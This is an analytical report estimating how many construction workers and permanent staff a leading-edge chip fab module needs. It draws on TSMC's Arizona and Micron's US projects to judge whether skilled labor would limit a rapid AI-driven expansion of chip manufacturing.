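# Skilled labor for an explosive expansion of chip manufacturing: how many workers it would need, and whether they would be the limit

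## The question and the units it is counted in

Semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, make computer chips on discs of silicon. Building one employs several thousand construction workers for years, and running it requires a permanent staff of engineers and technicians. Some accounts of very fast AI progress rely on the world's capacity to make advanced chips growing several-fold within a few years, which would take many electricians, pipefitters and process engineers. Whether enough of them exist, or could learn the work in time, is mostly a question of numbers. The published numbers are easy to misread because one announcement gives the total number of people who ever work on a building site, while another gives only the number there on the busiest day.

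### Why chip capacity matters to explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth rests on a feedback loop. AI systems do work that people pay for, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips run more copies of the AI and train better ones, which earn more revenue. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from a careers nonprofit, illustrates the incentive with rough, hypothetical figures. A chip costs about $2 an hour to run, but if it could do the job of a human knowledge worker, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. At margins like that, companies would pour trillions of dollars into making more chips. The overview also reports that frontier AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year while their revenues grew four- to fivefold.

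Eventually, orders exceed what existing fabs can make, and the loop then depends on building new ones, which is the slow part. 80,000 Hours estimates five to twenty years for loops that run through hardware and robots, compared with months for AI that improves its own algorithms. In its research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the Oxford institute Forethought also expects physical growth to start later and run slower than growth in AI's cognitive abilities, relying first on human workers directed by AI and later on robots.

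More computing power does not always require more fabs, though. Between 1971 and 2011, according to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a single chip rose a million-fold. The gain per chip came from innovation and economies of scale, and if AI speeds up chip design, some future growth will likewise require no new fabs or workers to build them. But a few years is only long enough for one or two generations of production technology. For capacity to grow several-fold or more within a few years (a "takeoff-scale expansion" from here on), much of the growth probably has to come from processing more silicon, which requires more fabs. The number of fabs needed varies considerably between scenarios.

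### What a fab is and how its capacity is measured

Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023) describes a building about 70 feet tall with four levels. Chips are made on one level, the cleanroom, where the air is heavily filtered, and the other three levels support it. The building holds about 1,200 production machines, which the industry calls tools, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment.

The tools work on wafers, which in modern fabs are silicon discs 300 mm across. One tool lays a thin film on the wafer, another coats it with a light-sensitive layer, and a third prints a pattern on that layer with ultraviolet light. Others etch the pattern into the film or bombard the wafer with ions to change how it conducts electricity. The wafer repeats this cycle many times, going through thousands of steps in a modern process, before a saw cuts it into chips. AI chips need "leading-edge" fabs, which have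 the most advanced production processes. These fabs print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month (WSPM), the number of wafers it begins to process each month. OECD's *The chip landscape*, an analysis of fabs worldwide, defines it as the maximum a fab can process in a month, and notes that it does not depend on the type of chip, the chip's size, or yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). WSPM is therefore a good measure of a fab's size but a poor measure of how many usable AI chips it produces. The OECD counts in equivalents of the older 8-inch wafer. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a fab that starts 25,000 of them a month is listed as about 56,000. All WSPM figures below are for 300 mm wafers.

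Company names for fabs are inconsistent. TSMC, the world's largest producer of advanced logic chips, calls its whole location in Phoenix, Arizona "Fab 21". NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), a US government review of that location, describes three fabs there, Phases 1, 2 and 3. In this report, "site" means the whole location and "fab module" means one separately built production unit on it, which is what companies usually mean by a phase. "Fab" remains the general word for the factory.

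For leading-edge logic a module comes to about 20,000 to 30,000 WSPM. The evidence for that range is indirect but it hangs together:

- TSMC sorts fabs into size classes, and the middle one, "mega", starts about 25,000 wafers a month. Its "giga" class exceeds 100,000, which is four or more modules.
- Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* cites reports that two or three phases of one Taiwanese site together reached around 60,000 in 2023.
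- Global Semi Research, a newsletter working from an interview with an unnamed expert, gives 25,000 as TSMC's standard phase. This is weak evidence on its own.

Other companies build differently. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's newest Arizona fab at about 40,000 when full, so it would count as more than one module.

Counting in modules only makes sense if the modules are similar. TSMC's are roughly similar by design. According to NIST, the company copies an existing "Model Fab" in Tainan as closely as the Arizona site and local rules allow. But modules on one site share warehouses, water treatment, contractors and some personnel, so a third module should need somewhat fewer additional people than the first did. Multiplying a single-module headcount will therefore tend to slightly overstate how many workers a large site needs.

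### From shell to full production

Builders divide the work slightly differently but agree on the order. Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska, writing for the industry association SEMI, names three stages. First, crews build and enclose the structure, the "core and shell". Next comes the fit-out, which is mostly mechanical, electrical and plumbing work and includes the cleanroom. Finally, installers bring in the tools and connect them. JE Dunn, another contractor, has a similar sequence and stresses that each stage depends on the others, so it plans backwards from tool installation.

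That last stage is easy to underestimate because workers have to run and test every line connecting the process tools to power, water, gases, chemicals and exhaust. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reports that Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, told an industry symposium that a large fab can house 2,000 of these tools, with an average of 50 connections each.

A fab does not produce at capacity as soon as its tools are installed. The operator first runs some wafers through the entire process to check the equipment, a run known as "first silicon", and then raises output step by step, which is called the production ramp. The OECD classes a fab as under construction while the building goes up and the tools go in, and as in production from first silicon. A count of fabs "in production" can therefore include some that produce very little.

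TSMC began building Phase 1 in Arizona in April 2021, and NIST expected volume production by the first half of 2025, about four years later. Phase 2 started in February 2022, with volume production then due in 2028. Tom's Hardware has since reported a target of the third quarter of 2027, which is still about five and a half years after the start. That period cannot be treated as continuous work, because companies time modules to demand and funding, and a shell can stand empty for a while.

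### Who does the work

Four groups of workers matter, and they are poor substitutes for one another.

The construction trades, which include ironworkers, concrete crews, and above all electricians, pipefitters and welders, build the shell and fit it out. Ordinary building experience is not enough because, as Yue points out, they also have to learn contamination control and how to work in a cleanroom. Tool installers set the machines in place, connect them and bring them to specification. Some come from the same trades, and some are the tool makers' own field engineers. The operating staff are the engineers, technicians and others who run and maintain the finished fab. *Semiconductor fabs*, a review of US construction problems by the consultancy McKinsey, calls them "a very different type of talent" from the builders.

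The last group, workers at the fab's suppliers, rarely appears in a fab's job figures. They build the scanners and other tools or make the gases, chemicals and blank wafers. Some work on the fab site. NIST notes that two gas companies are building their own plants inside the boundary of TSMC's Arizona facility. Most work far away, at ASML or its suppliers. If chip capacity is to multiply, these workforces have to grow too, because new fabs could be fully staffed and still lack tools if suppliers hadn't hired enough people to build them.

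Demand for builders and operators also grows differently, because a construction crew can move on to another module when it finishes one, while operating staff stay. The number of builders needed therefore depends on how many modules are under construction at a time, and the number of operators on how many modules exist. An expansion that adds the same number of modules each year needs a roughly constant number of builders and a growing number of operators. If the number added each year keeps doubling, as in the more extreme scenarios, the number of builders has to double each time as well.

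### Three numbers for one site

Job figures for construction come in three kinds. The peak on-site workforce is the largest number of construction workers present at one time. Cumulative construction jobs count everyone who works on the project, however briefly. A worker-year is one person working for one year.

In an invented project, one module is built over four years. On average, 800 people work on the site in the first year, 3,000 in the second, 4,000 in the third and 1,200 in the fourth, which adds up to 9,000 worker-years. The peak is 5,000 people, in the busiest month of the third year. If workers come and go with the stages of construction and stay nine months on average, 12,000 different people will have worked on the project (9,000 divided by 0.75). All three figures are correct, so a contractor planning parking might cite the peak of 5,000, an economist the 9,000 worker-years,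 and a governor opening the plant the 12,000 people who worked on it.

Announcements often mix these units. For TSMC's three Arizona fabs, NIST lists over 20,000 "accumulated construction jobs", a figure from the Greater Phoenix Economic Council. For the memory maker Micron's planned site in New York, with four fabs, ConstructConnect, a construction news service, reports up to 4,200 workers on site daily at peak periods. The TSMC figure is almost five times as large for fewer fabs, but most of the gap is probably due to comparing a cumulative count with a peak, and to Micron's plan to stretch the work out to 2041. NIST's *Micron Community Impact Report* (2024) gives the New York site 4,500 "construction jobs" with no qualifier. This is probably a peak or something like one, because it is so close to the other Micron figure. All of these figures are forecasts rather than observed headcounts,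 and the Phoenix one comes from a body whose business is to attract investment.

Worker-years are the right unit for scaling up because they measure the amount of work and do not change merely because the schedule does. They also convert directly into the size of the workforce. If each module takes 9,000 worker-years and the world finishes ten a year at a steady pace, about 90,000 people are at work on modules at any time. Adding up the peak workforces of ten modules would give 50,000, which is too low because each project lasts four years and about forty are under way at once. Adding up their cumulative jobs would give 120,000, which counts workers again each time they move to another project.

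Contractors often record labor in hours, which convert easily to worker-years. Blaschitz estimated that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million work hours to build, according to Semiconductor Digest. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is 15,000 to 20,000 worker-years.

A count in worker-years doesn't show how fast a project is built, and doing the same work faster takes more people at once. Blaschitz said that a US fab takes 38 months from permitting and design to its first wafers, and showed a very large one in Taiwan that took about 20. If the invented project's 9,000 worker-years were spread evenly over 38 months, an average of about 2,800 people would be on site. Over 20 months, the average would be 5,400. In practice, Taiwanese crews probably need fewer hours too, since they build fabs all the time.

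### When a shortage is a limit

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace, so more of any other input would not speed things up. Suppose a country has enough builders to finish ten modules a year, enough money for twlve, and enough EUV scanners and other tools for six. It will finish six, even if it trains twice as many builders. If instead the tool makers raise their output to fifteen modules' worth, the country will finish ten, and builders will be the binding constraint even though their number hasn't changed. So the industry can be short of labor, with everyone complaining about hiring, while something else limits the number of fabs.

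Yue writes that the biggest constraint on the present boom is skilled labor rather than capital or technology. McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs* estimates that $400 billion of US projects in advanced industries, including chips, would need about 200,000 to 300,000 more skilled laborers such as electricians, welders and pipefitters. These are serious claims from people close to the work, though Skanska sells construction and McKinsey sells advice about it. But they describe a shortage at roughly today's wages. An electrician wiring houses or data centers this year could wire a fab next year if the job paid enough, and builders mostly haven't had a reason to pay that much.

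In a takeoff-scale expansion, a chip might earn ten or a hundred times what it costs to run, and tripling every electrician's pay would then be a minor expense. The shortage that matters is therefore the kind that no wage could fix in the time available. Suppose a certain kind of cleanroom pipefitting takes four years to learn and 10,000 people can do it. Over two years, higher pay can bring back retirees, attract people from abroad, get people to work longer hours, and persuade pipefitters from neighboring specialties to retrain. It can't give newcomers four years' experience in that time, though over eight years it can produce a great many experienced workers. Whether labor is a hard limit depends on the deadline as much as on the number of workers, so a claim that "there aren't enough workers" needs to specify a wage and a date.

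It also depends on what machines can do. In this report, "without automation" means with today's level of fab automation and no general-purpose robots. Modern fabs are already highly automated. Automated systems deliver many of the chemicals and gases, and Tom's Hardware describes how TSMC uses software to schedule its tools and decide when to clean their chambers. Present-day staffing figures already reflect this automation, so they serve as the no-automation baseline without adjustment.

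## How many people it takes to build one fab

Building a leading-edge fab module takes about 4,000 to 7,000 construction workers at the peak and roughly 8,000 to 18,000 worker-years in total. Both ranges are estimates, because chipmakers rarely publish monthly counts of builders on site. Estimating the total means working from a few daily counts and the length of the project.

The estimate of 4,000 to 7,000 workers at the peak comes from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, a 2026 analysis of Musk's plan to make chips for his own companies. It also estimates that 10,000 or more people take part over a full build. Tom's Hardware gives no source for the peak range, so it needs checking against particular sites, starting with TSMC's in Phoenix, where the company has reported how many people were at work.

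### TSMC's three numbers in Arizona

In June 2023 TSMC said that 12,000 workers were on its Arizona site every day, according to Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction* (2023). This is an actual headcount rather than a planned one. It covers two modules, because Phases 1 and 2 were both under construction and Phase 3 had not begun. An even split would give 6,000 workers per module.

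The 12,000 workers were probably not split evenly between the two phases. TSMC had finished the Phase 1 building in mid-2022 and had been moving tools into it since December, while Phase 2 was about sixteen months into construction. If Phase 2 had 4,000 people, Phase 1 had 8,000, which is above the top of the range from Tom's Hardware. But some of the 12,000 were probably working on buildings that serve both modules, such as the warehouse and the water plant. So 6,000 is a reasonable figure for one module, but it could easily be off by 2,000 in either direction.

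The cumulative forecast of more than 20,000 jobs for the first three fabs looks low. In the invented project, 12,000 people worked on a site whose workforce peaked at 5,000, a ratio of 2.4. The same ratio would give Arizona about 29,000 people for its first two modules alone. "More than 20,000" may be a cautious floor. NIST's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (November 2024) places these jobs "over the next five years", so the forecast may also leave out people who had left before then.

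The largest number is 40,000. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for three more fabs, two packaging plants (which assemble finished chips into usable parts) and a research center. TSMC said this would create 40,000 construction jobs over four years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's $165B Arizona Investment to Create 12,000 Jobs* (2025). That could be the number of different people, which is how Tom's Hardware uses it, or it could be worker-years, since economic-impact studies often count one job for one year as a "job". If it is worker-years, the crew would average 10,000 over the four years, somewhat smaller than the crew of June 2023. The number can hardly be a daily headcount, since that would be more than three times the largest crew TSMC had reported there.

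Reading the 40,000 as worker-years allows a rough check. Tom's Hardware prices a leading-edge logic fab at about $25 billion to $35 billion and one phase of a packaging plant at $2 billion to $3.5 billion, so the three fabs account for perhaps nine-tenths of the $100 billion. If labor is proportional to spending, each fab takes about 12,000 worker-years. If the 40,000 are instead people who stay nine months on average, as in the invented project, each fab takes about 9,000. I would not rely heavily on either estimate, but both are at least the right size.

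### Micron's sites

Micron's American projects provide a second set of figures, but they are only loosely comparable because Micron makes memory chips, which need fewer tools than logic chips, and its fabs are very large. ConstructConnect's *Micron Technology Delays Megafab Construction in Clay, NY* (2025) lists each of the four New York fabs at 1.2 million square feet, half of it cleanroom.

In New York, the peak of 4,200 workers a day occurs once for each fab and lasts about six months. Buck's *One Year in on Construction of Micron's $15 Bil Boise Campus* reports that Micron's builders in Boise, Idaho, expected at least 4,000 workers at the peak of a four- to five-year project. NIST lists 4,500 construction jobs for each of the two sites.

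NIST gives a total of 10,500 construction jobs "over a 20-year time period" for Micron's subsidized American sites. This appears to be the sum of the peak workforces at three sites rather than a cumulative count, since 4,500 jobs in New York and 4,500 in Idaho leave 1,500 for Manassas, Virginia, where Micron is expanding an existing plant.

An older estimate for Micron's New York fabs conflicts with the company's later environmental review. *The Economics of Micron in Clay New York* (2022), a memo by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, reports that officials expected 5,000 construction positions in each year of the development. Over 20 years that would be 100,000 worker-years, or 25,000 per fab, and the average crew would be larger than the peak in the review. Most likely, somebody described a peak of 5,000 as an annual level.

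All of the Micron figures are forecasts. In May 2026, crews were still preparing the ground and excavating at the New York site (Nehme, *Micron NY Update*, 2026). SMACNA, the sheet-metal contractors' association, expects about 3,000 workers there by 2027 (*Micron Project Expected to Reach 3,000 Construction Workers*, 2026).

Micron's 4,000 to 4,500 workers per fab and TSMC's figure of about 6,000 per module both fall within the Tom's Hardware range of 4,000 to 7,000. They may not independently confirm that range, since Tom's Hardware may well have had these same projects in mind.

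### How the crew rises and falls

Earthmoving crews come first, and they need few skills specific to chipmaking. Micron's target in New York is about 80% local labor, from ten counties, though Nehme gives that figure only for the early work. Ironworkers and concrete crews then put up the shell.

The crew grows most during the fit-out, when electricians, pipefitters and sheet-metal workers work inside the building. NIST's review of TSMC's Arizona site gives some indirect evidence for this. NIST concluded that only making the Phase 2 shell weathertight would take "far fewer workers on site" than completing the module.

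Tool installation overlaps with the end of the fit-out. Equipping a cleanroom typically takes about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Send More Taiwanese Workers to U.S*. NIST expects about 1,000 tools in each Arizona module. Blaschitz gave an average of 50 connections per tool, so each module would need about 50,000 connections to pipes, ducts and cables.

Suppose, for illustration, that each connection takes 40 hours to run and test. The 50,000 connections then take 2 million hours, or 1,000 worker-years. That is less than a tenth of the module's labor, but nearly all of it falls within about a year, and a pipefitter who has never worked in a cleanroom can't do this work right away. So the project needs its scarcest skills late, when most of the money has been spent and a delay costs the most.

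As the lines pass their tests, the builders leave and the operating staff take over. On a site with several modules, the construction crew may shrink very little at this point. Micron plans to begin each New York fab while it is fitting out the one before, so that construction never stops. Construction Owners' *Micron's Boise megaproject accelerates as first chip fab nears equipment installation* describes crews in Boise blasting rock for the second fab while the first approached tool installation.

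### From headcounts to worker-years

The number of worker-years is the average crew multiplied by the number of years. In Arizona, work on the first two modules took about four years, from April 2021 to about the spring of 2025, when TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that construction of the second fab was finished. The only published headcount is from the third year, so the crew sizes for the other three years are guesses. The crew was probably smaller before and after the third year, because the site began as empty desert and, in May 2024, NIST described Phase 1 as nearly complete and Phase 2 as partially complete.

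| Period | Published daily count | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to March 2022 | none | 1,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | none | 5,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 12,000 (June 2023) | 11,000 | 11,500 | 12,000 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | none | 6,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Worker-years, two modules | | 23,500 | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Worker-years per module | | 11,750 | 15,000 | 18,000 |

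In the middle case the average crew is 7,500, or about 63% of the peak. The total leaves out most of the tool installation in Phase 2, which was still to come, but it includes roads, warehouses and water treatment that later modules will share. The undercount and overcount may roughly cancel, though nobody outside TSMC can know.

The same method gives fewer worker-years per fab for Micron. If the New York crew averages 50% to 63% of its peak of 4,200 workers over the 15 years from 2026 to 2041, the four fabs take about 32,000 to 39,000 worker-years, or 8,000 to 10,000 each. The estimate for Boise is about the same, based on an average of 2,000 people for four to five years.

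Blaschitz's estimate is higher, at 15,000 to 20,000 worker-years, but it is for a large fab with up to 2,000 tools. A module with half as many tools should take more than half as much labor, perhaps 9,000 to 13,000 worker-years, because the structure and the main utilities don't shrink in proportion to the number of tools.

Together, these figures suggest a central estimate of about 12,000 worker-years for one module, with 8,000 for a favorable case and 18,000 for a difficult one. If the crews in these headcounts work 50 hours a week, each worker-year is about 2,500 hours rather than 2,000, and the same job would need 25% more people working 40-hour weeks.

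### The dispute over Taiwanese specialists

TSMC had hoped to start production in Arizona in early 2024, but by mid-2023 the installation of cleanroom tools and building systems was running late. The company and its contractors planned to send more than 500 skilled workers from Taiwan by July and were asking US authorities for faster visas, according to a Nikkei report summarized by Tom's Hardware. The group included technicians experienced in installing tools and in building the mechanical and electrical systems of fabs.

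TSMC said the project had reached a "critical phase handling all of the most advanced and dedicated equipment" and needed skilled specialists. It said they would stay for a limited time and would not affect the 12,000 workers on site or its hiring in the United States. The company then delayed the opening of the first fab from late 2024 to 2025 and blamed a lack of specialized labor.

Local unions attacked TSMC for trying to bring in foreign workers, Manufacturing Dive reports. The suggestion that Arizona's workers weren't skilled enough especially offended them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC and Arizona labor unions come to agreement*.

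TSMC and the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents the building unions, announced an agreement in December 2023. TSMC agreed to give priority to domestic workers and help develop union training. The trades council said it intended to recruit enough skilled workers for TSMC's contractors, according to *TSMC, AZBTC agree to partnership*, published by the Greater Phoenix Economic Council. TSMC later promised, as a condition of its federal subsidy, that apprentices would make up at least 15% of the labor on the construction site, according to NIST.

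Both sides had something to gain from their version of events. The company could blame the delay on the labor market instead of its own planning, and the unions could win work for their members. The first fab reached volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date, but Taiwanese specialists and local crews both worked on it, so that doesn't settle who was right.

Five hundred people are about 4% of 12,000. If TSMC's account is even roughly correct, a site with thousands of builders fell behind because it lacked a few hundred with particular experience. A project can therefore have enough construction workers in total and still be delayed by a shortage in one trade.

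It's also unclear how much of the problem was a lack of skill in the ordinary sense. One TSMC contractor told Nikkei that Taiwanese cleanroom builders found it hard and expensive to communicate with foreign crews in an unfamiliar setting, and that workers who already knew the chip suppliers would save time. Part of the problem, then, was that Arizona crews didn't know TSMC's way of working, and they should have learned much of it by the time they equip Phase 2.

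### What moves the figure

How long a fab takes to build depends heavily on the country, and the labor hours probably do too. TSMC uses nearly the same design in Arizona as in Taiwan, so design explains little of the gap in schedule between them. Local rules explain some of it. The Arizona site needs more than 600 permits, according to NIST. Construction Dive reports that a county executive in New York attributed Micron's delay of two to three years to longer construction cycles and labor shortages.

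All of the site headcounts above are American, and most of these crews were new to fabs on this scale, so the figures may well overstate what the same module would take in Taiwan. But a faster build needs more workers at once. If a module took 12,000 worker-years and the builder finished it in 20 months, the average crew would be 7,200 and the peak about 11,500, using the Arizona ratio of average to peak. The range of 4,000 to 7,000 applies to projects that take three to five years, and a much faster build would need well over that unless its crews were also much more efficient.

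Repeat builds on one site should need less labor, because later modules share buildings with the first and the crew has learned from its mistakes. If each doubling of the number of modules cut the labor per module by 10% (an assumed rate), and the first module took 12,000 worker-years, the fourth would take about 9,700 and the eighth about 8,700. Micron's forecast for New York uses the same peak workforce for all four fabs, so it doesn't appear to include any such reduction.

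Prefabrication moves labor off site more than it reduces it. Contractors can assemble pipe racks, ducts and electrical equipment in a workshop and bring them to the site in large sections. This shortens the job and lowers the peak number of workers on site, and workshop labor is usually more productive because people repeat the same task under better conditions. But a site headcount leaves out the workshop labor, so a small construction crew may partly reflect work done elsewhere.

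A rapid expansion would reduce the labor saved through experience. Each time the number of sites doubled, about half of an average crew would be new to fabs, even if every experienced worker stayed. The twentieth module might then take as much labor as the first one in Arizona, particularly during tool installation, where a few hundred inexperienced people can delay everyone else.

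## How many people it takes to run one fab

A leading-edge fab module needs about 2,000 permanent employees if it shares a site with other modules, and about 3,000 if it is the first one there. Both numbers are smaller than the crew that builds it. TSMC, which is still building in Phoenix, employed 3,500 people in Arizona in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Arizona Buildout Projected to Support More Than 21,000 Jobs* (2026). A White House spokesperson put the number of construction workers on the newest part of the Phoenix site at 12,000 to 15,000, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*.

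### Staff per module and per wafer

Staff numbers are most useful when the same source also gives the fab's capacity, as TSMC did in December 2022. It said its first two Arizona fabs would make over 600,000 wafers a year and create 4,500 direct jobs, according to EP&T Magazine's *TSMC chip fab underway in Arizona*. That is about 50,000 wafers a month, or two modules of 25,000, with about 90 employees per 1,000 WSPM.

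TSMC's later figures cover only jobs, so capacity has to be inferred from the standard module size. TSMC had over 3,000 employees in Arizona by March 2025, a few months after the first fab reached volume production (Evertiq's *TSMC details its $100 billion Arizona investment*, 2025). Rose Castanares, president of TSMC Arizona, expects to need 6,000 by the time the third fab opens at the end of the decade (Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix*).

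| Site | Staff | Kind of figure | Capacity in WSPM | Staff per module | Staff per 1,000 WSPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, one fab running | 3,000 | observed, 2025 | 25,000 (assumed) | 3,000 | 3,000 ÷ 25 = 120 |
| TSMC Arizona, two fabs | 4,500 | company plan, 2022 | 50,000 (company) | 2,250 | 4,500 ÷ 50 = 90 |
| TSMC Arizona, three fabs | 6,000 | company forecast | 75,000 (assumed) | 2,000 | 6,000 ÷ 75 = 80 |
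| TSMC Arizona, six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center | 12,000 | company forecast | 150,000 (assumed) | 2,000 | 12,000 ÷ 150 = 80 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 3,500 | company plan | 50,000 (target) | 1,750 | 3,500 ÷ 50 = 70 |

Only the first row is based on people already at work, and its ratio depends on the assumed capacity. The ratio is 150 if the first Arizona fab can start 20,000 wafers a month and 100 if it can start 30,000. Allowing for this uncertainty, the ratios run from about 70 to 150. They all use capacity rather than output, so a fab that is still ramping up has more staff per wafer than the table shows.

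The Samsung row is less reliable than the TSMC rows because its job figure may cover buildings that the wafer target leaves out. The 12,000 figure is also less reliable than the 6,000. Taiwan News, citing another newspaper, attributes it to Castanares, but she told Axios only to expect growth "at a similar clip" after the third fab, so it may just be 6,000 doubled. The White House has since projected "more than 10,000" direct jobs for the site, which TSMC now wants to expand to twelve fabs and packaging plants. A bigger site is unlikely to need fewer people, so the White House figure is probably a minimum.

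Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona, with about 40,000 WSPM when full, is hard to compare with the others because Intel's job figure covers only new hires. Intel was adding to a campus that already had several fabs, and existing employees would also work on the new ones. When Intel announced Fab 52 in 2021, it promised about 3,000 permanent jobs for that fab and a neighboring one together. If the two were the same size, that would be only 38 new hires per 1,000 WSPM.

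### Why the first module needs more people

In TSMC's figures, going from one fab to three adds 3,000 people, or 1,500 per fab. If the first fab also needs 1,500 for its own work, the other 1,500 of its 3,000 employees must be doing work that later fabs don't need to repeat. By this pattern, two fabs would need 4,500 people, exactly the number in the 2022 plan. Six fabs would need 10,500, which leaves 1,500 of the forecast 12,000 for the two packaging plants and the research center.

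The close fit is only weak evidence for the rule, because most of these figures are round numbers from one company's planners, who may well have used a similar rule themselves. Still, it makes sense that part of a site's staff doesn't grow with the number of modules. A site needs one management team, one purchasing department and one human resources office, and its modules can share laboratories and a water plant.

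Some of the extra 1,500 are there because the site is new. A fab needs staff well before it makes anything. TSMC's first 250 or so Arizona employees joined in April 2021, the month construction began and about three and a half years before volume production, according to the Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees* (2021). New staff have to test the tools, adapt procedures and train each other, which takes more people than routine production. In July 2026 the second fab was about to receive its equipment, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026), so some of the 3,500 people on the payroll that year were probably preparing it for production.

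This may also explain why TSMC's original estimate was too low. In 2021 it expected the Arizona project, then a single fab, to create 2,000 jobs, but the project had created over 3,000 soon after that fab began volume production. The higher number matters more in a fast expansion than in normal times, because many sites would be new and most would be preparing their next module.

Larger fabs also tend to need fewer workers per wafer. They have more tools of each kind, so one specialist can look after more tools, and some jobs need the same number of people whether the fab starts 20,000 wafers a month or 40,000. This may partly explain Samsung's low ratio.

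The largest differences come from which workers are counted. TSMC's 4,500 are its own employees. EP&T Magazine includes them in a total of 10,000 high-tech jobs that the two fabs would create, while Taiwan News' *Taiwan’s TSMC ups Arizona investment to US$40 billion* (2022) cites Reuters for a total of 13,000, with suppliers providing the rest. These totals work out to 200 and 260 people per 1,000 WSPM, compared with 90 for TSMC's own employees.

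Some of these supplier jobs are inside the fab. Toolmakers keep service engineers at their customers' sites to repair and upgrade the machines, and contractors often do the cleaning, run the gas supply or maintain parts of the building. A chipmaker that leaves more of this work to suppliers will report a smaller staff, even though its fab needs just as many people. The ratios in the table cover only the chipmaker's own employees, so they are a lower limit on the number of people who keep a fab running.

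A reasonable central figure for scaling up is 2,000 employees per module, or 80 per 1,000 WSPM. An additional module on an established site might need 1,500, and the first module on a new site might need 3,000.

### What people do when the wafers move themselves

In a modern 300 mm fab, wafers travel in sealed pods, usually 25 to a pod, on small vehicles that hang from tracks under the ceiling, so almost nobody carries them. Software assigns each pod to its next tool, which loads the wafers and runs its program, called a recipe, automatically. The remaining workers mostly keep the tools and the process within very narrow limits.

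Axios reports that most TSMC employees in Arizona are either engineers, who need a college degree, or technicians, who don't. Each process engineer is responsible for a few of the thousands of steps in making a chip. They watch the measurements, adjust the recipes when a film is slightly too thick or an etch too deep, and decide whether doubtful wafers can continue. Integration engineers look at how the steps affect one another, because an error in one may only show up as a dead chip several weeks and hundreds of steps later. Equipment engineers try to find out why a type of tool keeps failing and how to make it run longer.

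Equipment technicians do the physical work. The inside of an etching chamber gets coated with residue and its parts wear out, so technicians regularly stop the tool, open it, clean it and replace parts. Then they run test wafers to check that it gives the same result as before. They also respond when a tool stops unexpectedly, which often means working out whether the fault is in a pump, a valve, a sensor or the robot arm that handles the wafers.

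Facilities staff work mostly outside the cleanroom. They run the systems that supply extremely pure water, gases, chemicals, cooling and clean air, and that treat exhaust and waste water. A short interruption in any of these systems can ruin wafers throughout the building.

Fabs run day and night, so a post that always needs someone must be filled 168 hours a week. That takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for vacations, illness and training. If half of a module's 2,000 employees work in shifts, only about 200 of those shift workers are there at any given time. With about 1,000 tools in the module, each of them has five tools to look after, in addition to the work of running the utilities.

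Fabs could perhaps manage with fewer people, but they have little reason to try. A module that costs $30 billion and is written off over five years costs $6 billion a year. If its 2,000 employees cost an average of $150,000 a year each (an assumed figure), the whole staff costs $300 million a year. Cutting 500 jobs would save $75 million a year, but the fab would lose more than that if its output fell by 1.5%. Present staffing therefore reflects how cheap people are compared with the machines, and a fab that couldn't find enough workers could probably run with fewer and produce somewhat less.

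### How long the jobs take to learn

Learning times can only be estimated roughly because they depend on the person and the tool. A new technician can learn the cleanroom rules and basic safety in a few weeks, and routine maintenance on one type of tool in six months to a year. Learning to deal with unfamiliar faults alone takes about two years. Facilities technicians who come from a power station, refinery or water plant already know most of their trade and may need only a few months to learn the site. Engineers need a four-year degree and then a year or two in a fab before they can take charge of a process step. The people who lead the effort to start a new production process usually have five to ten years of experience.

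TSMC's practice is consistent with these estimates. It sent part of its first group of Arizona recruits to Tainan, Taiwan, for a 12- to 18-month training program, when it had no fab in Arizona for them to practice in yet. They studied process engineering and device physics, and worked next to mentors in a fab that was already making 5-nanometer chips, the most advanced in production at the time. TSMC later helped set up a ten-day course for technicians at local community colleges, but Axios describes it as an introduction to the industry. Technicians in the company's apprenticeship program earn their certificates while working full-time at TSMC.

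Workers can learn in a classroom how plasma etching works and which valve to close first, but it's much harder to teach them what a particular etching tool's readings look like in the days before a part fails, or which of ten small deviations will matter 300 steps later. Much of this knowledge is specific to one company's recipes and tools, and some of it probably isn't written down. People learn it when something goes wrong on a working production line and a more experienced colleague shows them what to do.

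The number of people who can train at once therefore depends on the number of working fabs and mentors. Suppose a module with 2,000 employees can take one trainee for every five employees, or 400 at a time, and each stays for 15 months. It then trains 320 people a year. If a new module needs 1,000 people with this training, the existing module takes about three years to supply them. It could take more trainees, but its experienced staff would then spend more time teaching, and its output might suffer.

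A company can also send people who already know the work. Shilov, citing the New York Times, reports in *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies* that about half of the 2,200 employees TSMC had in Arizona at one point came from Taiwan. That would be roughly one experienced employee for every new one, though some of the Americans had surely worked in other companies' fabs.

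It is less clear whether TSMC needed that many. A lawsuit accuses the company of favoring Taiwanese employees for promotion, and Shilov mentions conflicts over long working hours. Managers who prefer colleagues with the same language and habits would bring more people from home than the technology requires. The figure of one half is therefore better evidence of what TSMC found convenient than of the minimum it needed. Still, a new site with hardly any experienced people would be very hard to start.

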